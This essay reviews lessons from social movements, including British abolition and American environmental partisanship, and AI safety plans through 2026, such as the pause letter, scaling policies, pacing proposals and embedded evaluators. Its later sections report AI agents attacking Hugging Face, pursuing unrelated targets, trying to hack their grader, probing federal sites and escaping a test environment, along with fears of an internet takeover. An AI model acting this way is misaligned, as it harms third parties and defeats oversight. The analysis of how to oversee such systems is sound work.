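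In 1787 a small, mostly Quaker group in London founded a committee to end the British slave trade. In peak years British ships carried as many enslaved Africans across the Atlantic as those of all other nations combined. The institute's history of the movement is *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017).

One member, Granville Sharp, wanted the committee to demand an end to slavery itself. The others also hoped for that eventually, but thought the trade was an easier target. To free people in the colonies, Parliament would have had to overrule colonial legislatures and take away what British law treated as property. So many enslaved people died in the West Indies that planters depended on new arrivals. The committee expected that if the trade ended, planters would have to treat enslaved people much better, or slavery would gradually die out.

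Quakers were a marginal group, so they recruited Anglicans, including Sharp and the young Thomas Clarkson, as their public representatives. William Wilberforce, a conservative MP, agreed to lead the campaign in Parliament. In Manchester, which sold large amounts of cloth to slave ships, one in five people signed a petition against the slave trade. Local campaigners then wrote to the chief magistrate of every major British town. The committee printed 7,000 posters showing how captives were packed into a ship, and Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, toured the country with his bestselling autobiography. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with 390,000 signatures, more than the number of people who could vote.

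Women could neither vote nor sign the petitions. After the House of Commons rejected abolition in 1791, they organised a boycott of West Indian sugar. Between 300,000 and more than 500,000 people took part, and sales fell by a third to a half. But in August 1791 enslaved people had revolted in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, which grew a third of the world's sugar. As its output collapsed, the price of sugar from other colonies rose sharply. This helped the British planters whom the boycott was meant to hurt, and the boycott declined.

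| Year | Proposal | Commons vote (for–against) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | End the trade | 88–163 | Rejected |
| 1792 | End the trade in 1796 | 151–132 | The House of Lords delayed it until the session ended |
| 1793 | End the trade | 53–61 | Rejected |
| 1796 | End the trade | 70–74 | Rejected |
| 1798 | End the trade | 83–87 | Rejected |
| 1804 | End the trade | 124–49 | The Lords postponed it |
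| 1806 | Ban sales to France and its allies | 35–13 | Became law |
| 1807 | End the trade | Passed without a count | Became law after a 100–36 vote in the Lords |

Britain's abolition campaign lost momentum when the country went to war with revolutionary France in 1793. Opponents associated abolition with French radicalism and blamed abolitionists for the revolt in Saint-Domingue. In 1795 the government limited public meetings to 50 people, which made it very hard to organise petitions. An abolition bill failed in the Commons by four votes in 1796. It might have passed if several supporters had not gone to the opera, which their opponents reportedly paid for. But the Lords would almost certainly have blocked the bill, so its defeat in the Commons probably did not delay abolition by a decade.

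In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen persuaded Wilberforce to try a narrower bill, which would stop Britons from supplying enslaved people to France and its allies. The attorney general introduced it as a war measure. Abolitionists in the Commons barely mentioned the evils of slavery, Wilberforce did not speak, and few members attended. The resulting law cut off a quarter of the British slave trade by one estimate and three-quarters by another.

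The tactic worked, but other things had also changed. The prime minister, William Pitt, had died early that year, and his successor, Lord Grenville, was more committed to abolition and had more influence in the Lords. The slave trade then became a major issue in a general election for the first time. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

### Emancipation and its price

Slavery did not die out as the committee had expected, although the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from about 775,000 to 665,000 between 1807 and 1833. In 1823 campaigners formed a society to seek gradual emancipation. Parliament responded with reforms such as limits on whipping and a day of rest on Sundays, but left them to the colonial legislatures, which largely ignored them. Anthis and Anthis think this refusal pushed moderate politicians towards emancipation.

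Women's groups pressed for faster action. Elizabeth Heyrick published a pamphlet demanding immediate emancipation in 1824, and in 1830 the women's society in Birmingham decided to withhold its donation until the national society gave up gradualism. At the end of 1831 enslaved people in Jamaica rose up and burned more than 200 plantations. The army suppressed them within a month, but officials warned that Britain could lose its colonies in a wider revolt, as France had lost Haiti. A reform of Parliament in 1832 was also expected to halve the number of members with West Indian interests.

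By then the planters' lobby was fighting mainly for compensation. Under the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, the government paid slave owners £20 million, roughly 40 percent of its annual budget. The people they had enslaved received no money, and most had to keep working for the same owners as unpaid "apprentices" for 45 hours a week for up to six years. Apprentices went on strike, half a million British women signed a petition, and the system ended early, in August 1838.

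### Economic and moral explanations

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery once slavery no longer served the country's economic interests. Some estimates support him. The economist Philip Coelho estimated that Britain lost £1 million a year on its West Indian colonies between 1768 and 1772. A member of Parliament calculated in 1807 that the colonies' net income had fallen by half or more in the previous decade. Planters had gone into debt to grow more sugar after Saint-Domingue collapsed, and Napoleon then shut them out of much of the European market.

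The historian Seymour Drescher disagrees, arguing that slavery was more important to the British economy around 1800 than ever before or after. These claims are less contradictory than they look, because a large trade can still lose money, and planters can go bankrupt while shipowners and merchants prosper.

Britain also paid heavily for abolition. Naval patrols and other measures to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost about £12.5 million, and indirect costs may have added £16 million. The economic historian Robert Fogel found that British consumers paid 48 percent more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery. A country acting only in its economic interest would have had little reason to accept these costs.

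But morality alone can't explain why Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, since the public had already petitioned in huge numbers in 1792. By 1807 planters were weaker, and France had lost Saint-Domingue, so members of Parliament no longer had to fear that it would dominate the sugar market if Britain left the trade. The United States banned the trade at the same time without any large antislavery movement. Its enslaved population was growing without imports, so a ban cost its planters little. The most plausible account is that British campaigners created the demand for abolition, and that the slump and the Haitian Revolution weakened the objections enough for Parliament to accept it. Nobody knows how much later abolition would have come without the campaigners.

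Historians used to present emancipation as a gift from a benevolent elite. Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that assesses animal charities, studied the British abolition campaign and found that before 1807 the role of enslaved people was limited to a few former slaves who could write and speak in Britain. That is true of the campaign itself, but the rebels of Saint-Domingue did more than any petition to change the economics of sugar. In explaining the emancipation law of 1833, Fogel emphasises the aristocracy, which he thinks accepted emancipation to calm a public that was also demanding reforms at home. He believes the law would have passed even without the parliamentary reform of 1832.

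### Lessons from several movements

By 2021 the institute had completed five case studies. In *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, Harris (2021) compared them with studies by other researchers, covering movements such as Fair Trade and the campaigns against abortion and the death penalty. Harris scored the movements on 43 measures, including how far they changed the law and how much of their effort went into each tactic, and looked for correlations.

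The 43 measures form 903 possible pairs. If none were related, testing every pair at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce about 45 "significant" correlations. Harris tested only some pairs, but did not correct for the number of tests, and left out some correlations that seemed misleading. In one of the remaining correlations, movements that relied more on corporate campaigns were less successful. But Fair Trade could hardly avoid dealing with companies, so its tactics may reflect its goal rather than explain its results. Harris used the scores as only one aid to judgement, and the main lessons depend more on examples.

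Histories of social movements repeatedly find that incremental reforms can backfire. The American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, apparently meant its model penal code to challenge the death penalty, but states used it to write new death penalty laws that courts would accept. Lawsuits over prison conditions may have encouraged states to build more prisons, and Fair Trade standards seem to have fallen as large companies joined. But these examples don't show that bolder demands are safer. Several American states abolished the death penalty in the early twentieth century and then brought it back. In Britain, the slavery reforms of 1823 failed but still helped the case for emancipation.

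Harris also found that legislators sometimes act without public support, and that their own attitudes matter more than public opinion. The 1806 bill shows that a useful law can pass with little public attention, although many Britons already opposed the slave trade. The evidence that publicity makes laws harder to pass is weak, and more successful movements tended to put more effort into education and changing attitudes. Bypassing the public is riskier where voters can overturn a law in a referendum.

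The third lesson is to build professional credibility before seeking mass support. American opponents of the death penalty made more progress when lawyers, judges and European governments spoke out first than when they began with grassroots campaigns. Harris also cites the British abolitionists, who fit the lesson poorly. They chose respectable spokesmen, but they began petitioning within months of founding their committee, and Parliament took another 20 years to act. This lesson therefore has the weakest evidence of the three.

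Some of the evidence for Harris's comparison came from Animal Charity Evaluators, which had already ended its own series of studies of social movements. It began the series in 2014 and published studies of children's rights, fat activism, environmentalism and British antislavery. Animal Charity Evaluators explains that research interns wrote each study, usually in three months, which some of them said was too short. The quality varied, and since the interns then left, there was little chance to improve their work. The group would have needed more staff time and perhaps a specialist, so it dropped the series when it set its priorities for 2018. It still thinks the history of other movements is useful and draws on it in other research.

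### How American environmentalism became partisan

British abolitionists suffered when people associated their cause with French republicans, and recovered partly because they could later present it as patriotic. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French empire in 1802, so opposing the slave trade now set Britain apart from its enemy. American environmentalists, by contrast, lost much of their support in one party.

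Republicans used to be more supportive of environmental protection. Farber points out in *The Conservative as Environmentalist* that the conservative leader Barry Goldwater publicly supported it and that President Reagan personally championed the ozone treaty. In the 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say the government spent too little on the environment. Heninger (2024) shows in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* that this gap closed by the end of the 1980s and then grew much wider, mostly because Republican support collapsed. The parties were 15 points apart in 1997 on whether global warming would seriously threaten their way of life, and more than 50 points apart in 2021.

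Heninger argues that this partisan divide was not inevitable. In a 2021 survey of 17 rich countries, seven had no significant gap between left and right in people's willingness to change how they live because of climate change. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea are about as politically divided overall as the United States, but they are hardly divided on this issue.

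Heninger blames environmentalism's partisanship mostly on choices made around 1990. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* describes how environmentalists and climate scientists allied with Democratic politicians. The Sierra Club, a large environmental group that had mostly stayed out of party politics, endorsed Bill Clinton and Al Gore in 1992, and their administration then proposed an energy tax. Heninger thinks environmentalists neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen, which gave fossil fuel companies a chance to win them over.

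The timing fits, but other events happened in the same years. Mother Jones' *When Did Republicans Start Hating the Environment?* (2014) mentions the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio and a bitter fight over logging in forests where the northern spotted owl lives. *A review of why did environmentalism become partisan* objects that Heninger gives little evidence that environmentalists ignored Republicans and does not say what they should have done instead or what would have followed. It suggests that conflict may have been unavoidable once governments proposed policies that would seriously hurt fossil fuel companies.

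The comparison with other countries is evidence against the idea that environmentalism always divides left from right, but it is weaker evidence against this objection, because few of those countries have a fossil fuel industry as large and politically powerful as America's. Heninger's account would be more convincing if environmentalists in another major oil- or coal-producing country had sought support from both left and right and avoided a split.

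Partisanship does not seem to have helped the environmental movement. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* finds that overall public support stayed flat or fell, that Congress passed fewer major environmental laws, and that policy swung back and forth as presidents changed. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Senate approved four environmental treaties unanimously. Between 1989 and 2001, the United States signed four that the Senate never approved, including the Kyoto Protocol. But given its cost, Kyoto might have failed in a less divided Senate too.

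## AI safety's own plans and their results so far

People who worry about advanced AI have made several plans, and some are now old enough to check. In 2023 campaigners asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, dropped a promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Companies halted or delayed training three times in the second half of 2026. Most of the evidence on what these plans achieved comes from people who took part in them.

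### The 2023 pause letter

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI company to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if companies refused. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that companies followed them. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures.

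No major company announced a pause. Euronews (2023) reported that Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic released Claude 2 in the following months, but neither model was more powerful than GPT-4, so they didn't strictly go against the letter. Google went against it more clearly, saying in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Writing for the organisers a year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) said in *The Pause Letter* that companies had, if anything, sped up.

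Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian six months after the letter that he had not expected it to stop the companies, because "no company can pause alone". In an interview republished by AIPressRoom, he said the letter's key goal was to make people feel safe expressing their fears about AI, and that it had done so. The letter doesn't mention that goal. It may still have been the organisers' main aim, but a plan is easier to call a success if its makers name the aim afterwards. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, also said he never thought anyone would agree to the pause, according to Fortune (2023), and a month later he launched his own AI company.

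Governments paid more attention to AI after the Pause letter. Marcus, who had signed it, gives it some of the credit in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*. Aguirre lists an American executive order, a summit in Britain where 28 countries promised to cooperate, and the European Union's AI Act. But the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the letter could at most have influenced its final form. The other two had several possible causes. Millions of people had started using ChatGPT a few months before the letter, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a separate statement on the risk of human extinction. The letter probably made such fears more respectable, but nobody has measured by how much.

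The pause letter may also have done harm. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023) that its writers had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. Other critics accused them of exaggerating what AI could do.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks concluded that good intentions can't overcome the pressure to race. In comments reported by Analytics India Magazine, he suggested building a "pause button" for use if things became much more dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the timing was wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them, so extra time would have been of little use. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for the sake of experiments, but a weaker one to the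 letter's proposal, since companies could have agreed on safety rules and auditors without a more powerful model to study.

### The plan many researchers shared in 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of blog posts, sets out the plan that its author thinks the AI safety community was following in mid-2024:

1. Buy time. Companies would promise to stop if their models became too dangerous. A less attractive alternative was for a careful company to get far enough ahead that it could afford to slow down for many months.
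2. Get useful work out of AI. Researchers would build systems that could double or triple their productivity, and find ways to keep those systems under control. The methods did not have to work on anything much more powerful.
3. Turn that work into technical and policy solutions before anyone built AI far more capable than people.

The first step assumed that nobody could stop AI development soon, but that companies and governments might accept a pause once the danger was obvious. The second assumed that fairly weak AI could still do valuable research, and the third assumed that people could describe the remaining problems clearly enough for AI to work on them. The whole plan also assumed that researchers had too little time to solve these problems by themselves.

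The AI safety community put much of its effort into Anthropic, tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for controlling existing models. It put the least into the third step, which many people hoped to improvise when the time came.

*Have we already lost?* argues that much of this had gone badly by early 2026. Most companies' promises were weaker than hoped, AI was advancing quickly, and the most ambitious research programmes had not produced major results. Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, so any mistake by its leaders would affect much of the field. The American government openly opposed AI safety. The paper's author had co-written an early proposal for the company promises, which makes the criticism of them more believable.

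The last post of *Have we already lost?* said that other parts of the plan had held up. Most government safety institutes and company safety teams still existed, the American public remained sceptical of AI, and Anthropic's models had become as good as OpenAI's. Simple methods of controlling AI had worked on more capable models than some people expected, and the post reported no sign of models coherently pursuing goals of their own.

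That last judgement soon looked too optimistic. In July 2026, it became public that a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei writes that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

Readers also disputed how much of the field had supported the plan. One called it "the Constellation Plan", after a research centre where several AI safety groups and some AI company staff work, and said that others in the field had worked to keep different plans going. Another rejected the series' claim that the community barely exists outside Anthropic, since many organisations work on safety elsewhere. A third thought the claim was plausible for technical research but false for policy and public opinion. The series is therefore good evidence of what one well-connected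 group believed, but weaker evidence about the whole field.

### What became of the promises to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the company promises, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic said it would have to pause training if progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

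The promise always had exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. But many people thought the promise was firm. A critic wrote in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had described it that way more than a dozen times.

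In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Anthropic (2026) also published its own assessment of how the policy had worked.

| What Anthropic hoped for | What it says happened |
|---|---|
| The policy would force it to build better safeguards | It did, including filters against biological and chemical weapons that went live in May 2025 |
| Other companies would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within months, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require published safety frameworks |
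| Reaching a danger level would persuade others to act | Tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had reached one |
| Governments would help with the hardest safeguards | American federal policy moved towards competition and growth |

The date the filters went live is easy to confirm, but it is harder to establish whether Anthropic's framework led other companies to write their own. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's. Governments were also pressing for such frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish one. Some of the 11 might therefore have written a framework without Anthropic's example, though perhaps a different one.

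Anthropic's admission that parts of its plan had failed is more believable than its claims of success, but it also supported the company's case for dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and could no longer do useful safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger level, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

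Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as better than retaining a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They welcomed Anthropic's new public reports on risk but noted that the company would mostly be "grading its own homework". However, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted any company's safety promises.

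Nobody can know whether Anthropic's original promise would have worked, because the company changed it before reaching the higher levels. The first step of the 2024 plan required companies to stop when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic, which had gone furthest in promising this, decided it could not stop alone.

### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily halted training after the attack on Hugging Face became public. The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without stopping all development.

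The employees asked for much less than the 2023 letter had. They wanted the ability to slow down, much like Hendrycks's pause button, but did not say when anyone should use it. This probably made it easier for senior people to sign.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, soon offered more detail. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the American government:

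- a temporary ban on improving the most capable models
- a rule that companies spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish
- a ban on using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended
- a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside experts judging whether companies stay below it

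The second option would leave only 5 percent of a company's computing power for everything else, including making models more capable. The fourth is the group's ideal, but it only works if experts can estimate such risks, and Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had reached even one danger level. A limit of 1 percent a month is also high, since a company that stayed exactly at it would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year (1 − 0.99¹²).

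In September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which he compared to bank supervision. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He said the plan was urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

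The second step faced a legal challenge within a week. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei on September 12, the day his essay appeared. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argue an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require reduces the value of what customers pay for.

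The plaintiffs object to rivals making their own agreement, not to AI regulation or to companies asking for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said companies need not wait for one. Antitrust law mainly restricts agreements between competitors, so slowing down alone carries much less legal risk. But companies are reluctant to do that, which is why Amodei wanted an agreement.

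Later that month OpenAI halted training again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites over the summer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that its agents had also just escaped from a secure test environment, even though OpenAI had strengthened its security after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it would resume only once it had better safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

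OpenAI's two pauses show that a leading company will stop training when something has visibly gone wrong, but they are little evidence that it would stop because of a warning or a test result. The first pause didn't fix the problem. Any wider slowdown would need the support of the US government. President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers.

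### The first embedded evaluators

In October Anthropic began the first step of Amodei's plan by opening its offices to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help people misuse AI. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive details.

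A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement could not work. Gyges wrote that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works from Constellation, the shared research centre. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to refuse the job.

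METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early test of the arrangement, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and, where it could, described the kinds of evidence removed. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. That is still better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, but it doesn't answer Gyges's concern about METR's independence.

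### A six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was not prompted by an incident. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

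The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will do little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) compares the delay with two versions of another measure, a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
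|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

On these figures, Anthropic has to delay pretraining by two to three weeks for each day of postponement. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model and keeps researchers from using their best tool straight away. The estimates come from a model with very wide margins of error, and the waiting-period estimates assume that companies keep the waiting periods in place for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

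Even if Lifland's estimate is right, the delay may have been useful. Anthropic's stated purpose was better security and alignment for one model, and six weeks may be enough for some improvements. But if continued research makes up for most of the lost time, Anthropic is probably giving up less of its lead than Amodei's description suggests. A reader of StanislavKrym's post replied that the company was making other sacrifices too, such as moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

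Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time the world needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that a full pause would let authoritarian countries build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would pause now while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Measures like waiting periods could reduce the danger substantially if Amodei is right about the difficulty, but would be useful mainly as practice and as a first step towards something larger if Lifland is right.

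### Why participants are weak judges of their own effect

Amodei claims that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company's record supports this strategy. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few people mention it.

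Anthropic's chief executive knows what recruits tell him, but he can't see why a rival changed its mind. The rival may have been responding to regulators, customers or its own accidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's success pushes its rivals to build powerful AI faster. Judging the strategy would require comparing today's industry with one in which Anthropic never existed, and he has strong personal and financial reasons to think that comparison would favour Anthropic.

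Critics have their own policy goals. The AI Futures Project wants a much stricter policy, so it has some reason to find the present measures inadequate. But it publishes its model, so other people can change the assumptions and see whether the result holds.

Participants are more reliable about what they did than about what it caused. Outsiders can check whether a company stopped training or switched on a safeguard, but they would need a rival's internal records to learn why it copied a policy. Historians of the atomic bomb had such records from governments, but waited decades for many of them. A useful check on Anthropic's delay will come sooner. If pretraining starts in January, METR's staff will be able to see what changed during the six weeks, although Anthropic can still decide how much of the evidence METR publishes.

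## Which lessons carry over to AI

Few of AI safety's own plans are old enough to judge, so people in the field borrow lessons from other technologies, most often from nuclear weapons. A lesson is useful only if the cause of the original result is also present in AI. By that test, evaluators who work inside AI companies will probably learn things outsiders can't, as bank examiners do, but they lack the examiners' legal powers. China is unlikely to accept an agreement that keeps it behind the United States, and norms alone probably won't stop companies from building something this profitable.

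### What researchers take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, reviewed research that draws lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", then checked the works cited in the results. The review covers 43 works that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. These works deal with four problems.

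| Problem | Nuclear history used | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | From the discovery of fission to the first plans for international control | Secrets leak, so safety work can't wait until just before powerful AI arrives |
| International security | Deterrence and the arms race | Countries could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the computers |
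| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Inspectors should track advanced chips, much as they track uranium, because software is harder to monitor |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power plants | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set limit |

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can help even where the two differ. Some researchers only borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others use nuclear history as a warning, or point out that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of the bomb, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI easier to raise. The differences can also be informative. For example, if nuclear inspection worked because uranium is a physical material, an agency that tried to inspect AI software the same way would probably fail.

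This is a reasonable defence, but a review of published work can't show that the comparison led anyone to a better decision. Hatz also excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations, which probably removed some work by people who think the analogy has little to teach. Borrowed concepts can also mislead. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to tell who attacked it, but a company whose training run fails may not even know that anyone sabotaged it.

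### Critics and a rival model

Critics list many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI has uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can respond. No event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that companies make money by spreading their models widely. It also argues that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually.

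Not all of these differences make AI harder to control. Private companies train frontier models on chips from a small number of suppliers, which gives governments something physical to regulate. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. And once someone releases a trained model, other people can copy it without repeating the training.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and talk of a new Manhattan Project. Gibbons finds the command-and-control analogy partly helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from a released model comes later, through the people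 who misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release.

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. But American scientists put domestic control first in 1946, and this may have taken time they needed for the international talks.

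In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Coral called the nuclear comparison counter-productive and recommended learning instead from the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA. Governments and charities spent about $2.7 billion on the project between 1990 and 2003, funding laboratories in six countries. The American funders set aside 3 to 5 percent of their budgets for research on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed to publish new sequences within 24 hours.

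There is good evidence that this openness helped. The company Celera entered the race in 1998 and for a time controlled access to the genes it had sequenced first. The economist Heidi Williams found that those genes led to 20 to 30 percent less research and product development than genes in the public domain.

The funders of the Human Genome Project could demand openness because they were paying. AI companies pay for their own frontier models, so governments would need a law to get the same result. Publishing a DNA sequence was also fairly safe, while a published frontier model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and nobody could recall the model. The project's ethics budget would be easier to copy, although it offers no quick results. Congress didn't pass a general law against genetic discrimination in jobs and health insurance until 2008, five years after the project ended. The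 Human Genome Project is therefore a better example for publicly funded safety research than for the companies at the frontier.

### A test for transfer

Nobody can settle these disputes by counting similarities, because AI resembles almost anything in some respect. A better method is to test one lesson at a time:

1. State the mechanism, meaning what people did and why it led to the old result.
2. List the conditions the mechanism needed, preferably before thinking about AI.
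3. Check each condition against AI as it stands now.
4. Look for a case where people tried the same thing and it failed, which may reveal a missing condition.
5. Say how confident one can be, and in which part of the lesson.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026) applies lessons from nuclear command to military AI. As AI replaces soldiers and officers, control of a whole army could pass to a few people at the top, as control of nuclear weapons already has. Nuclear states use codes to prove that an order is genuine, and they limit how much of the force any one command post can reach. Some also require more than one person to approve a launch. Torges expects commanders to accept codes and limits on command posts for AI, because these protect their own control, but often to resist shared approval, because it restricts that control. The American president's sole authority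 over nuclear weapons supports this view. One condition for copying a safeguard is therefore that the people who must adopt it have a reason to want it.

### Bank examiners and AI evaluators

When Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies, he cited bank supervision as a precedent. Government examiners work inside all large American banks, and the largest have hundreds of them, according to the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group. Examiners question the staff and see records that outsiders can't, and their agencies can then force the bank to change.

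Some evidence supports both parts. Examiners' ratings contain information that public data don't, especially when examiners work on site, and banks admit losses sooner after an examination. Enforcement actions reduce risk-taking and payouts to shareholders. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) uses the working hours of Federal Reserve supervisors to estimate that supervision has a significant effect on a bank's risk. When the Fed moved staff to the largest banks after 2008, average risk across all banks rose. These results depend on a model of how the Fed assigns its staff, but they suggest that the number of examiners matters.

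Examiners can also be too lenient. At many state-chartered banks, state and federal examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two rate the same bank. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners.

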